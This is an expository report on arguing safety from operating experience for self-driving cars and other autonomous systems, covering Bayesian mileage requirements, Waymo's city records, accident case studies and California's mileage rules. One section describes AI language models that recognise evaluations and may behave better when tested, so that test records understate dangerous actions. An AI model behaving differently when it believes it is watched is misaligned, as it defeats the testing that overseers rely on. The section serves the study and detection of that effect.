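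The assessor has not said how bad the car might be in the remaining 10% of cases. The worst assumption is that its fatality rate would then be just above the human rate. Such a car would fail the requirement, but testing would take longer to expose it than a more dangerous one. The method also assumes that a car that meets the developer's goal only just does so. If g is the goal, h is the human rate and the car drives n miles without a death, then:

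confidence = 0.9 × e^(−gn) ÷ [0.9 × e^(−gn) + 0.1 × e^(−hn)]

A car that met the goal would have a 99% chance of producing this record over 69 million miles, and a car just above the human rate would have a 47% chance. The record therefore raises the odds that the car is good enough from 9:1 to 19:1, which is 95% confidence.

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires, but the reduction comes from the prior belief. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence in the goal would need 476 million miles. Only strong evidence could justify 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than human drivers.

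A death would greatly increase the number of miles needed. After one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A Bayesian who initially treated all failure rates as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. The developer might also have to start again, since a redesign after a death could make the earlier data obsolete, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) noted in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

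### How much an old record is worth after a change

To apply the car's record after a software update or a move to a new city, the assessor must also judge how likely the car is to be at least as safe after the change as before. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles the car would need to drive without a death if it had already driven 69 million miles before the change.

| Belief that the car is no less safe after the change | New miles needed |
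|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required because the old version might have been almost perfect while the new one is slightly worse than human drivers. A long safe record with the old version fits this possibility very well, so more old miles cannot rule it out. With 80% belief, no number of old miles can raise confidence in the new version above about 77%. With 99% belief, about 93 million old miles would be enough without any new ones.

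The new version needs 170 million miles, more than the 69 million that the original car needed, even though the original had no earlier record. This is because the assessor was 90% confident that the original car met the developer's goal, but has no such separate belief about the new version. If the developer verifies the new version as thoroughly as the old one, the assessor could add that belief and require fewer miles.

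The result therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor can justify 99% instead of 80%. A developer might cite its earlier updates as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives 99% only after 98 updates, none of which made the car less safe. The developer would also need a way to know that none of them did, which is the same problem it has with the new update.

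External data can help when only the conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. In their example, dangerous combinations of conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so they assume 90% confidence that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. They also assume 80% confidence that it meets a demanding goal in each season. Under these assumptions, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer scenarios, the thousand winter ones raise confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little.

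The 90% is still a judgement, because the method has no formula for deriving it from the 14% and 9%. The argument also fails when the new conditions are more dangerous, so a developer moving from summer to winter could not use it.

### Letting a fleet grow on its own record

A developer can also use the record to support a more limited claim. Showing that a car is safe for its whole life may take hundreds of millions of miles, but justifying another month of operation takes far fewer. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further a fleet can operate before the risk of a mishap becomes too high, with each safe period justifying a longer one.

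Let P be the assessor's prior belief that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, and let T be the amount of operation completed without one. If the fleet now operates for a further k × T, then:

confidence of no mishap = [P + (1 − P) × s^(k+1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × s]

Here s is the chance that a faulty system would have got through T without a mishap. Nobody knows s, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest confidence. That value is intermediate, because a very faulty system would probably have failed already and a slightly faulty one would probably survive the next period too. If P is 92% and k is 5, the lowest confidence is 95%, when s is about 0.69.

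| Further operation, as a multiple of the record | Prior belief needed for 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the last row the prior belief is almost as high as the final confidence, so the record contributes very little.

In an example by Bishop and colleagues, the developer requires 90% confidence of no mishap, and its prior belief of 80% gives a k of 3. Each test vehicle drives 10,000 km a month.

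| Month | Vehicles | Total vehicle-months completed | Further vehicle-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet stays at nine vehicles, it will use up the 39 vehicle-months in another 4.3 months. The first month has no earlier record to multiply, so the decision to begin depends entirely on the prior belief.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, so the allowance lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the period already completed. With a k of 5, one year of safe driving supports about another year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. If the factory doubled its output after five years, the remaining allowance would last 5.8 years instead of 7.2.

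The formula assumes that neither the system nor its mix of conditions changes, and that mishaps are independent. Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for trucks in a mine or driverless metro trains. For cars on public roads, they expect the assumptions to hold only for short periods between updates. A company that expands into a new city changes the mix of conditions at the same time as it relies on the formula.

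The prior belief is also more plausible for simple systems. Nobody could be 80% sure that a self-driving car has no dangerous fault. In the example, the belief is instead that the car would have at most one accident per 100 million km. Treating this as no accidents is accurate enough only for about the first 100 vehicle-months. A single mishap would also remove all the confidence the record had built up. Bishop and colleagues consider this appropriate for the early months, when a safe car should have no mishaps, but a large fleet will eventually have some even if it is acceptably safe.

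### Waymo's record in new cities

Waymo's expansion is the best evidence so far on whether performance carries over to new places. By early 2026, Waymo had opened its service to the public in 10 US cities and planned to add London (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). At first, a new city provides too little data to judge how well the cars perform there. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) reported no crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View, California, but did not compare its cars with human drivers in either place because the cars had driven so few miles there.

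Waymo has since published a comparison for Atlanta alongside those for its older cities.

| City | Injury crashes compared with human drivers | Crashes with an airbag deployed compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −72% | −77% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −85% |
| Los Angeles | −62% | −77% |
| Austin | −79% | −90% |
| Atlanta | −86% | −94% |

Performance seems to have held, since Austin and Atlanta, the newest cities in the table, did no worse than the others. However, the Atlanta figures are imprecise because Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles there by June 2026. If human drivers in Atlanta have injury crashes at the average rate in Waymo's comparison, the 86% reduction is based on about five Waymo crashes, and the true reduction could be from about 65% to 95%.

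Early results can also make a system look less safe in a city than it is. The IIHS study described earlier found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% above the human rate, an exception highlighted in the title of Lewinsky's article, *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. But the study ended in 2024, and Waymo had driven only about 800,000 miles in Austin by January 2025, according to InsideEVs. At the average human crash rate implied by the study, about three crashes would have produced this result. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate in Austin could have been anywhere from a fifth of the human rate to almost three times the human rate.

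*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) approaches the problem as an insurer would, who has to set a price for a new city before the cars have driven there. Jang used 648 crashes, including minor ones, that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, and estimated the mileage in each city. Austin had 10.2 crashes per million miles, Los Angeles 7.2, San Francisco 7.0 and Phoenix 2.9.

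These differences are probably overstated. Jang divided the miles among the cities by their shares of Waymo's cumulative mileage, which gives Austin 6%. But Austin accounted for 11% of the miles driven in these four cities in the first half of 2026. Using the shares from those six months would lower Austin's rate to 5.7, raise Phoenix's to 4.5, and give San Francisco the highest rate, at 7.0.

Insurers use a *credibility weight* to give a city's own record partial credit:

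estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

The weight Z given to a city's own figure rises with the number of miles. For Austin, Z was 0.12, so the city's estimate of 6.1 was much closer to the average of 5.6 than to its own figure of 10.2. For Phoenix, Z was 0.46.

A city with no miles has a Z of zero, so Jang tried to improve on the average by giving more weight to cities with similar roads, populations and human crash records. For Boston, which most resembled San Francisco, the model predicted 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.1 to 8.3, which is too wide to be much use. The central prediction is also lower than the rate in any city where Waymo's crashes were counted, probably because it leaves out the large effect the model attributes to the software version that most of the fleet was using.

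Jang tested the models by predicting each of the four cities from the other three. Using one average rate for every city gave very poor predictions. Allowing rates to vary between cities worked much better, but accounting for similarity did not improve the predictions further. Jang estimated that reliably detecting a benefit would take about 12 cities. Without data from that many, an assessor has little basis for claiming that a record from San Francisco should count for more in Boston than one from Phoenix.

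Waymo entered Austin and Atlanta with later software, so software improvements could have hidden problems caused by moving to a new city. Waymo does not break down its published mileage totals by software version, so outsiders cannot separate the two effects. None of the five cities gets much snow, so their results provide little evidence about a move to a colder climate.

### Systems that keep changing after release

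Updates are a particular problem for military systems. Armed forces buy hardware over decades but may need to update the AI models it carries within days or hours, according to *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026). Suppose 100 drones each fly two hours a day and receive new software every night. Each version logs 200 hours, so a day without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.015 per hour. If each drone instead learns from its own flights, each of the 100 resulting versions logs only two hours, and the upper bound for each is 1.5 failures per hour.

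Sofia and colleagues want developers to demonstrate incremental certification between 2027 and 2029. This requires the developer to show which earlier evidence still holds after a change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2021) suggests using records of change control and periodic reviews as evidence that a developer manages changes properly. Such records can show that somebody assessed each update, but not that the assessment was right.

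Some developers cite the trend in safety-driver takeovers across software updates instead of carrying over the miles themselves. If drivers have to take over less often after each update, the software appears to be improving. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted models of this trend to 51 months of Waymo's road tests and found the models useful for planning further tests. But the researchers warned against treating fewer takeovers as proof of greater safety, because drivers who trust the car more may pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. Bishop and colleagues add that repairs to a learned system might make its failure rate go up and down without any lasting improvement.

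Tate and colleagues argued that testing may never end for a system that learns continuously. They suggested designing such systems in tiers, so that an authority could license simple kinds of learning before more sophisticated ones. An authority might, for example, let a drone learn which routes save battery power while its collision-avoidance software stays fixed. The fixed software's past record would remain relevant only if the new routes did not take the drone into conditions it had rarely met.

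They also recommended monitoring the system while it operates, but a monitor that can change what the system does needs testing too. Their example was the Boeing 787, where developers built a check for misaligned transponder data into the software that corrected the problem. Nobody set a performance standard for the correction or monitored it during testing, so the developers did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

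## Cases where long experience gave false confidence

An argument from experience can go wrong at any step, from deciding what counts as a failure to matching the record to the new use. Accident investigations are the best evidence of how this happens, because they usually cover the system's earlier operation as well as the accident.

### Ariane 5 and the software from Ariane 4

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, had practically the same software as the system that had worked well on Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to this software.

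The software converted a figure related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Early in its flight, Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, so the figure exceeded the limit. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any error of this kind. The backup unit ran identical software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

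The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it continued for some seconds so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

Engineers had looked for such errors and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four. To limit the processor's workload, they left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

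The argument failed because nobody compared the conditions in the record with those of the new use. Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, because all would have followed Ariane 4 trajectories. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped them from the plan in 1992. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted that the reasons for this were technically valid, but saw "a definite risk in assuming" that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

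The Ariane 4 record supported the narrower claim that the software worked on Ariane 4's flight paths. Confidence in the hardware was also justified, because the board described both units as still healthy when they shut down.

### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. The fullest account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), is based on public documents because there was no official investigation.

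The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses, while the Therac-25 relied more on software. *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error implicated in deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences. The error appeared when an operator edited the treatment settings quickly. Leveson and Turner describe students triggering the error on a Therac-20 in Chicago, where it only blew fuses.

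The older machine's safe record therefore showed that the software and the interlocks together protected patients, but the Therac-25 kept only the software. A developer makes the same kind of change when it removes the safety driver from a self-driving car. A log of each time an interlock stopped the older machine, and why, would have been far more useful than a record of years without an injury.

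The manufacturer remained confident after the first accidents. Its engineers could not reproduce an overdose, so they assumed a hardware fault, made minor changes and declared that safety had improved by several orders of magnitude. But if engineers cannot reproduce an accident, their tests probably omit the conditions that caused it.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's cars had logged over 2 million autonomous miles before the crash, according to Intelligent Transport's *Uber has chosen NVIDIA technology for self-driving vehicles*. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the fleet had driven this test route about 50,000 times. The route was an 11.2-mile loop, so complete laps would amount to about 560,000 miles.

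NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. In one of the other two, Uber's car struck a bent bollard, and in the last the operator hit a parked car while steering away from an oncoming vehicle. This was reasonable evidence that the cars rarely drove into things while operators supervised them, but far too little evidence about deaths. By the 3/n rule, 2 million miles without a death give an upper bound on the cars' fatality rate of about 140 times the human rate.

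Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The software's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
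| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's movement history, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. Even after the delay, the software would not brake hard to reduce the force of a crash it could not prevent.

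Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers when the cars were in autonomous mode, and their training included spotting them. The fleet therefore had the relevant experience, but Uber had not used it to correct the software's assumptions. The mileage total could not show whether the software, the operator or the pedestrian had prevented a collision in those earlier encounters. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. If that is right, the sensors had provided enough information for the software to do so.

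According to Government Technology, Uber had not publicly used its first million miles to argue that its technology was safe. Mike Wagner, whose company tests autonomous software, said there that Uber's engineers were probably changing the code daily and using the miles to learn what to build. But Uber had great confidence in its operators. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one so it could run more cars. It had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking in autonomous mode. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

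The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. A long run of uneventful miles can therefore make operators less attentive, even though those miles were safe because of their supervision.

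### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had driven several million miles without a human at the wheel by 2 October 2023. That night in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. The car was tracking both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, and 4.8 seconds before it hit her it predicted paths for them that could meet, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, and immediate braking would have avoided hitting her. The car instead hit her at 18.6 mph, and its software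 misidentified the collision as a side impact. The car stopped, then began to pull over about a twentieth of a second later, before remote staff could assess the scene.

Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such a crash. Koopman objected that several earlier events could have served as warnings, including the pedestrian stopping in a traffic lane. He also noted that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. She did leave the lane in time, so a record that counted only collisions would have included that stretch as safe driving.

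Cruise recalled the software a month later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units and estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have a 61% to 95% chance of no such collision. With the same risk per mile, a fleet driving 15 million miles a month, as Waymo's did in the first half of 2026, would average one every three weeks to seven months.

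Miles are also a poor measure of the collision software's experience. The software chooses a response only after a crash, so its relevant experience is the number of crashes of each kind it has handled. Even several million miles may include no crash in which a pedestrian ends up under the car. Cruise based its estimate on past driving data and extensive simulation, which took about three weeks. It could in principle have simulated such crashes beforehand if someone had thought of them.

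Cruise's mileage was more useful for estimating the rate of ordinary crashes. In the comparison with ride-hailing drivers described earlier, Cruise had a significantly higher crash rate, so some of its record was already a reason for caution.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because the state said the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise stopped all driverless operations two days later. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The dispute over disclosure matters for any argument from experience because an outside assessor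 usually sees only the failures that the developer reports.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. This is a common situation with a clear rule, unlike the crash in San Francisco. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By then, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver.

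By late November, the Austin school district had reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year, including some after Waymo had changed the software. Waymo filed a recall in December covering about 3,000 vehicles, with a software update as the remedy. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

Waymo's safety comparisons count only crashes as failures, so a car that passed a bus without hitting anyone added miles to the record but no failures. Measuring coverage would not have revealed the problem either, because coverage does not include how the car behaves. Cameras on the buses revealed the Austin cases.

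Waymo's low crash rate is still good evidence about crashes in the places where it operates. But the rule about stopping for school buses exists because a child may step out unexpectedly, and a car can break the rule many times before a child does. If a child stepped out during one illegal pass in 10,000, a fleet would have a 99.8% chance of making 19 such passes without hitting anyone. To test a repair, a developer should count encounters with stopped school buses instead of miles. About 3,000 correct responses in a row would give an upper bound of one wrong response in 1,000.

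### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Crashes are rare while a human supervises a self-driving car, so developers often count *disengagements*, the occasions when the human takes over from the software. California collected these counts from companies testing there. According to *In 2018, Autonomous Vehicles Drove 2 Million Miles in California* (Brasuell, 2019), Waymo drove 1.2 million of those miles. Miles per disengagement looks easy to compare between companies.

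Before the Tempe crash, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo reported about 5,600 in California, according to New York Times reporting cited by 12News. Waymo's figure is about 430 times Uber's target, but the companies drove on different roads. Fortune (2017) made a similar point about Uber's earlier figures, many of which came from urban Pittsburgh, arguably a harder place to drive than a Californian highway.

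Definitions can change the result just as much. In March 2017, Uber's drivers took over about once every 0.8 miles on average. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reported that in the same month, Uber's cars drove 449 miles in a week on a loop at Arizona State University without any intervention that Uber classed as "critical". According to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, Uber's data also left out accidental disengagements and those at the end of a journey.

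More basically, the supervisor prevents failures that the record should contain. The software looks worse if a cautious driver takes over early and better if the driver is inattentive. On the night of the crash in Tempe, Uber's operator looked down for 26.5 seconds during her first lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. That distance would have counted as driving without a takeover. On the second lap she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, so a simple count would treat the fatal crash as one disengagement, the same as a takeover for unclear lane markings.

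Even so, Uber's low figure was a warning. Differences in roads and definitions probably do not explain a 430-fold gap, and *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reported that Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than competitors' for over a year. Frequent necessary takeovers show that a car is not ready to drive alone, but a car with few takeovers may not be ready either.

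The measure is easier to defend when one developer uses it to track its own progress, as Uber did by comparing each week's results with the previous week's. The developer can keep the definition of a disengagement the same, and a sudden drop in the figure after an update can quickly reveal a new fault.

Comparing miles per disengagement over time requires the same mix of driving. Suppose a car averages 10 miles per disengagement in the city and 1,000 on highways. If it drives equal distances on each, its overall average is about 20 miles. If the developer moves to 90% highway driving, the average rises to about 92 miles with no change to the software. Reporting the figure separately for each class of driving conditions, or repeating a fixed route after each update, avoids this problem but does not correct for drivers who intervene less as they come to trust the system.

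### AI models that recognise tests

Testing some AI models may change the behaviour that testers want to measure. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked language models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

That result concerns recognition, and a model that recognises a test may still behave normally. But if it behaves better in tests, its test record doesn't apply to actual use, even when the tasks are otherwise identical. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in one real task in 1,000, but never in a task that it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, 10,000 test runs will reveal about two dangerous actions instead of ten. If it recognises all of them, the runs will reveal none, and the 3/n rule will give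 an upper bound of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would push the bound further below the true rate.

Testers can look for this effect by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names or implausibly convenient opportunities to misbehave. They can also compare test results with monitored samples of real use. If the model behaves worse when these signs are absent, the original test runs should not count as relevant experience.

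## What regulators and standards accept as evidence of experience

Regulators must turn arguments about experience into requirements that developers can meet and officials can check. Some require a fixed amount of driving or flying. Others require tests of particular scenarios, or a safety case, and leave developers to justify how much experience is enough.

### California's mileage thresholds

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles and lifted its ban on driverless heavy trucks. A developer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

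The California DMV's two *Order to Adopt* documents, one for testing and one for deployment, set the minimum distances. All the miles must be driven in autonomous mode on public roads.

| Miles needed | Light vehicles | Trucks of 10,001 pounds or more |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Without a driver, before driverless commercial service | 50,000 | 500,000 |
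| Before a major change to the permitted operation | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Vehicles with a top speed of 25 mph need only 10,000 miles at each step.

The developer must drive the miles "throughout" the ODD. Trucks must also cover all the conditions in which they are intended to operate, but neither rule sets a minimum for each condition. Suppose a robotaxi will do 10% of its driving on wet nights, but only 250 of its 50,000 test miles were on wet nights. Even with no failures, the method described earlier for unevenly distributed miles gives an upper bound of 1,200 failures per million miles in service, 20 times the bound for test miles distributed like the miles in service.

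The required mileage report gives each vehicle's total mileage but doesn't break it down by weather or road type. An official looking for gaps in experience of these conditions would have to check the developer's safety case or ask for more data, which the rules allow.

Truck developers can log up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase outside California if they submit the same reports for those miles. At least 100,000 miles must be within the intended ODD in California. Conditions outside the state must be the same as, or comparable to, those in the intended ODD. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that "the same" means identical road types, lane layouts, speeds, environmental conditions and traffic. "Comparable" conditions need only be similar enough in important respects, such as road type, speed, climate, signs and markings.

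This is more specific than the "similar contexts" in Tate and colleagues' licensing proposal, but it still depends on an official's judgement. For example, traffic is listed under "the same" but not among the examples for "comparable". The DMV would have to decide how much 400,000 miles on quiet desert highways support the case for a truck that will work around the port of Los Angeles.

### Changes that require new miles

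A developer with a driverless testing permit needs new miles if it wants to:

- change the level of automation
- use a new type of road
- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- enter a new geographic area
- change the permitted days or hours
- remove or alter a restriction on operating conditions
- add a new make or model of vehicle

Software updates are not on the list. A developer could retrain its driving software after 49,000 miles, drive another 1,000 and still meet the threshold. If only the miles since the update counted, a failure-free record would give an upper bound of 3,000 failures per million miles instead of 60.

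The DMV proposed requiring developers to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core safety information. It dropped this requirement after commenters said that it was unclear which changes were material and that reporting them all would be burdensome. The DMV can still ask for a current description of the safety case when it investigates an incident.

### The evidence that accompanies the miles

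Miles count towards the thresholds even if failures occurred during them. The developer must report its crashes, hard braking and system failures from the previous year, and the DMV can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. Applicants for commercial service must also report occasions when a driverless vehicle became immobilised.

California's system-failure reports replace its disengagement reports. A developer now reports a takeover only if the safety driver was responding to a malfunction that prevented the system from driving reliably. The California DMV agreed with the industry that the old counts included too many routine and precautionary takeovers to be very informative about safety. Developers must report every qualifying failure, even if a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless.

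The new definition may still leave out important failures. Uber's software in Tempe did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, so it could have misjudged one while working as designed. A developer might classify a takeover in that situation as precautionary, but a cautious regulator would want to know about it. The old count would have included the takeover, along with many that did not matter.

Developers must also describe their safety case, including the evidence on hardware and software faults, machine learning, cybersecurity and daily operations. They do not have to submit all of that evidence, because the DMV thought it might be too technical and voluminous. The DMV may consult outside experts, but they too will start from the developer's description.

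If problems appear later, the DMV can reduce the fleet or restrict the places, weather and hours in which it operates. This resembles Tate and colleagues' proposal for licences that widen as evidence grows, except that the DMV can also narrow the licence.

### What the thresholds prove

By the 3/n rule, 50,000 failure-free miles give an upper bound of 60 failures per million miles for light vehicles, and 500,000 give a bound of six for trucks. Human drivers had about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles in the 2013 figures that Kalra and Paddock used for RAND. The bound is therefore about 32 times the human rate for light vehicles and about three times for trucks. The human figure covers all kinds of vehicle, so it is only a rough benchmark for trucks.

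| Vehicle's true crash rate | Chance of no crash in 50,000 miles | Chance of no crash in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 91% | 39% |
| Three times the human rate | 75% | 6% |
| Ten times the human rate | 39% | less than 0.01% |

Testing to the light-vehicle threshold would often miss a car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers, while testing to the truck threshold would almost certainly detect such a vehicle. But if the DMV required all 500,000 miles to be crash-free, it would also reject 61% of trucks that were as safe as the average human driver.

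Meeting either threshold provides little evidence about the fatality rate. Even 500,000 miles without a death give an upper bound on that rate of about 550 times the human rate. Miles with a safety driver are also weaker evidence about driverless operation, so adding the two phases together would overstate the evidence.

A threshold can be useful for other reasons. It excludes systems that fail often, since a car that averages one failure every 5,000 miles would average ten in 50,000. It also produces data on events more common than crashes. A car that brakes hard once every 1,000 miles will give engineers about 50 cases to investigate over 50,000 miles. Finally, it gives the developer time to practise maintenance, remote assistance and cooperation with the emergency services while the fleet is small.

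The time needed to drive the required miles depends on the size of a company's fleet. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove 50,000 miles about every two and a half hours. A start-up with five cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need 100 days to drive as far. A company with five trucks that each drive 500 miles a day would need 200 days per phase to drive 500,000 miles.

### The dispute over driverless trucks

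The director of the California DMV, Steve Gordon, said that the rules would support the industry's growth while improving public safety, transparency and accountability. Daniel Goff of the autonomous-truck company Kodiak AI said that the rules allow innovation while ensuring strong state oversight (CCJ, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). Texas and Arizona already had rules for driverless trucks, and California had fallen behind them. Kodiak received California's first permit to test autonomous heavy trucks in August 2026 (Herger, 2026, *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*).

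In the same month, the Teamsters union sued the DMV. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026), the case rests mainly on a state law that requires a detailed economic study of any regulation with costs or benefits above $50 million in one year. The union's lawyer put the cost of the rules at more than $280 million in the first year. Teamsters (2026) accused the DMV of using a shortcut meant for minor changes and of claiming that driverless trucks would not eliminate any jobs. The union wants the court to rescind the rules until the DMV has completed the study and consulted the public.

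The legal claim therefore does not depend on whether 500,000 miles are enough, although the union also objects on safety grounds. Its California co-chair, Peter Finn, argued that Waymo's experience shows autonomous vehicles cannot handle unexpected situations. He cited cars that blocked emergency services and robotaxis that stalled during a blackout in San Francisco. These cases support his concern about rare situations, but they do not show how often a truck with different software would fail.

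William Riggs, who directs a research initiative on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, rejected the claim that the DMV had rushed, pointing to more than a year of proposals, hearings and revisions. He also argued that human truck drivers have an inconsistent safety record because some fall asleep or drive while distracted or impaired. This is a reason to compare driverless trucks with human truck drivers, but comparing their rates of serious crashes would take far more than 500,000 miles of driving.

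### Flight hours for drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used a stricter kind of threshold for some drones. A manufacturer can support its application for a *type certificate* (the FAA's approval of an aircraft design) with *durability and reliability testing*. The drone must complete an agreed number of flight hours without crashing, losing control, leaving its permitted area or making an emergency landing outside designated recovery areas.

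The required hours depend on the risk to people on the ground. A simplified calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a falling drone could kill anyone within an area of 5 square metres. It flies over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, a fifth of whom are outdoors. The chance that a crash kills someone is then:

0.000005 km² × 1,000 people per km² × 0.2 = 0.001

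If the regulator accepts one death per million flight hours, the drone may crash at most once per 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, the manufacturer must fly 3,000 hours without a crash to show this with 95% confidence. Over farmland with 100 people per square kilometre, 300 hours would be enough.

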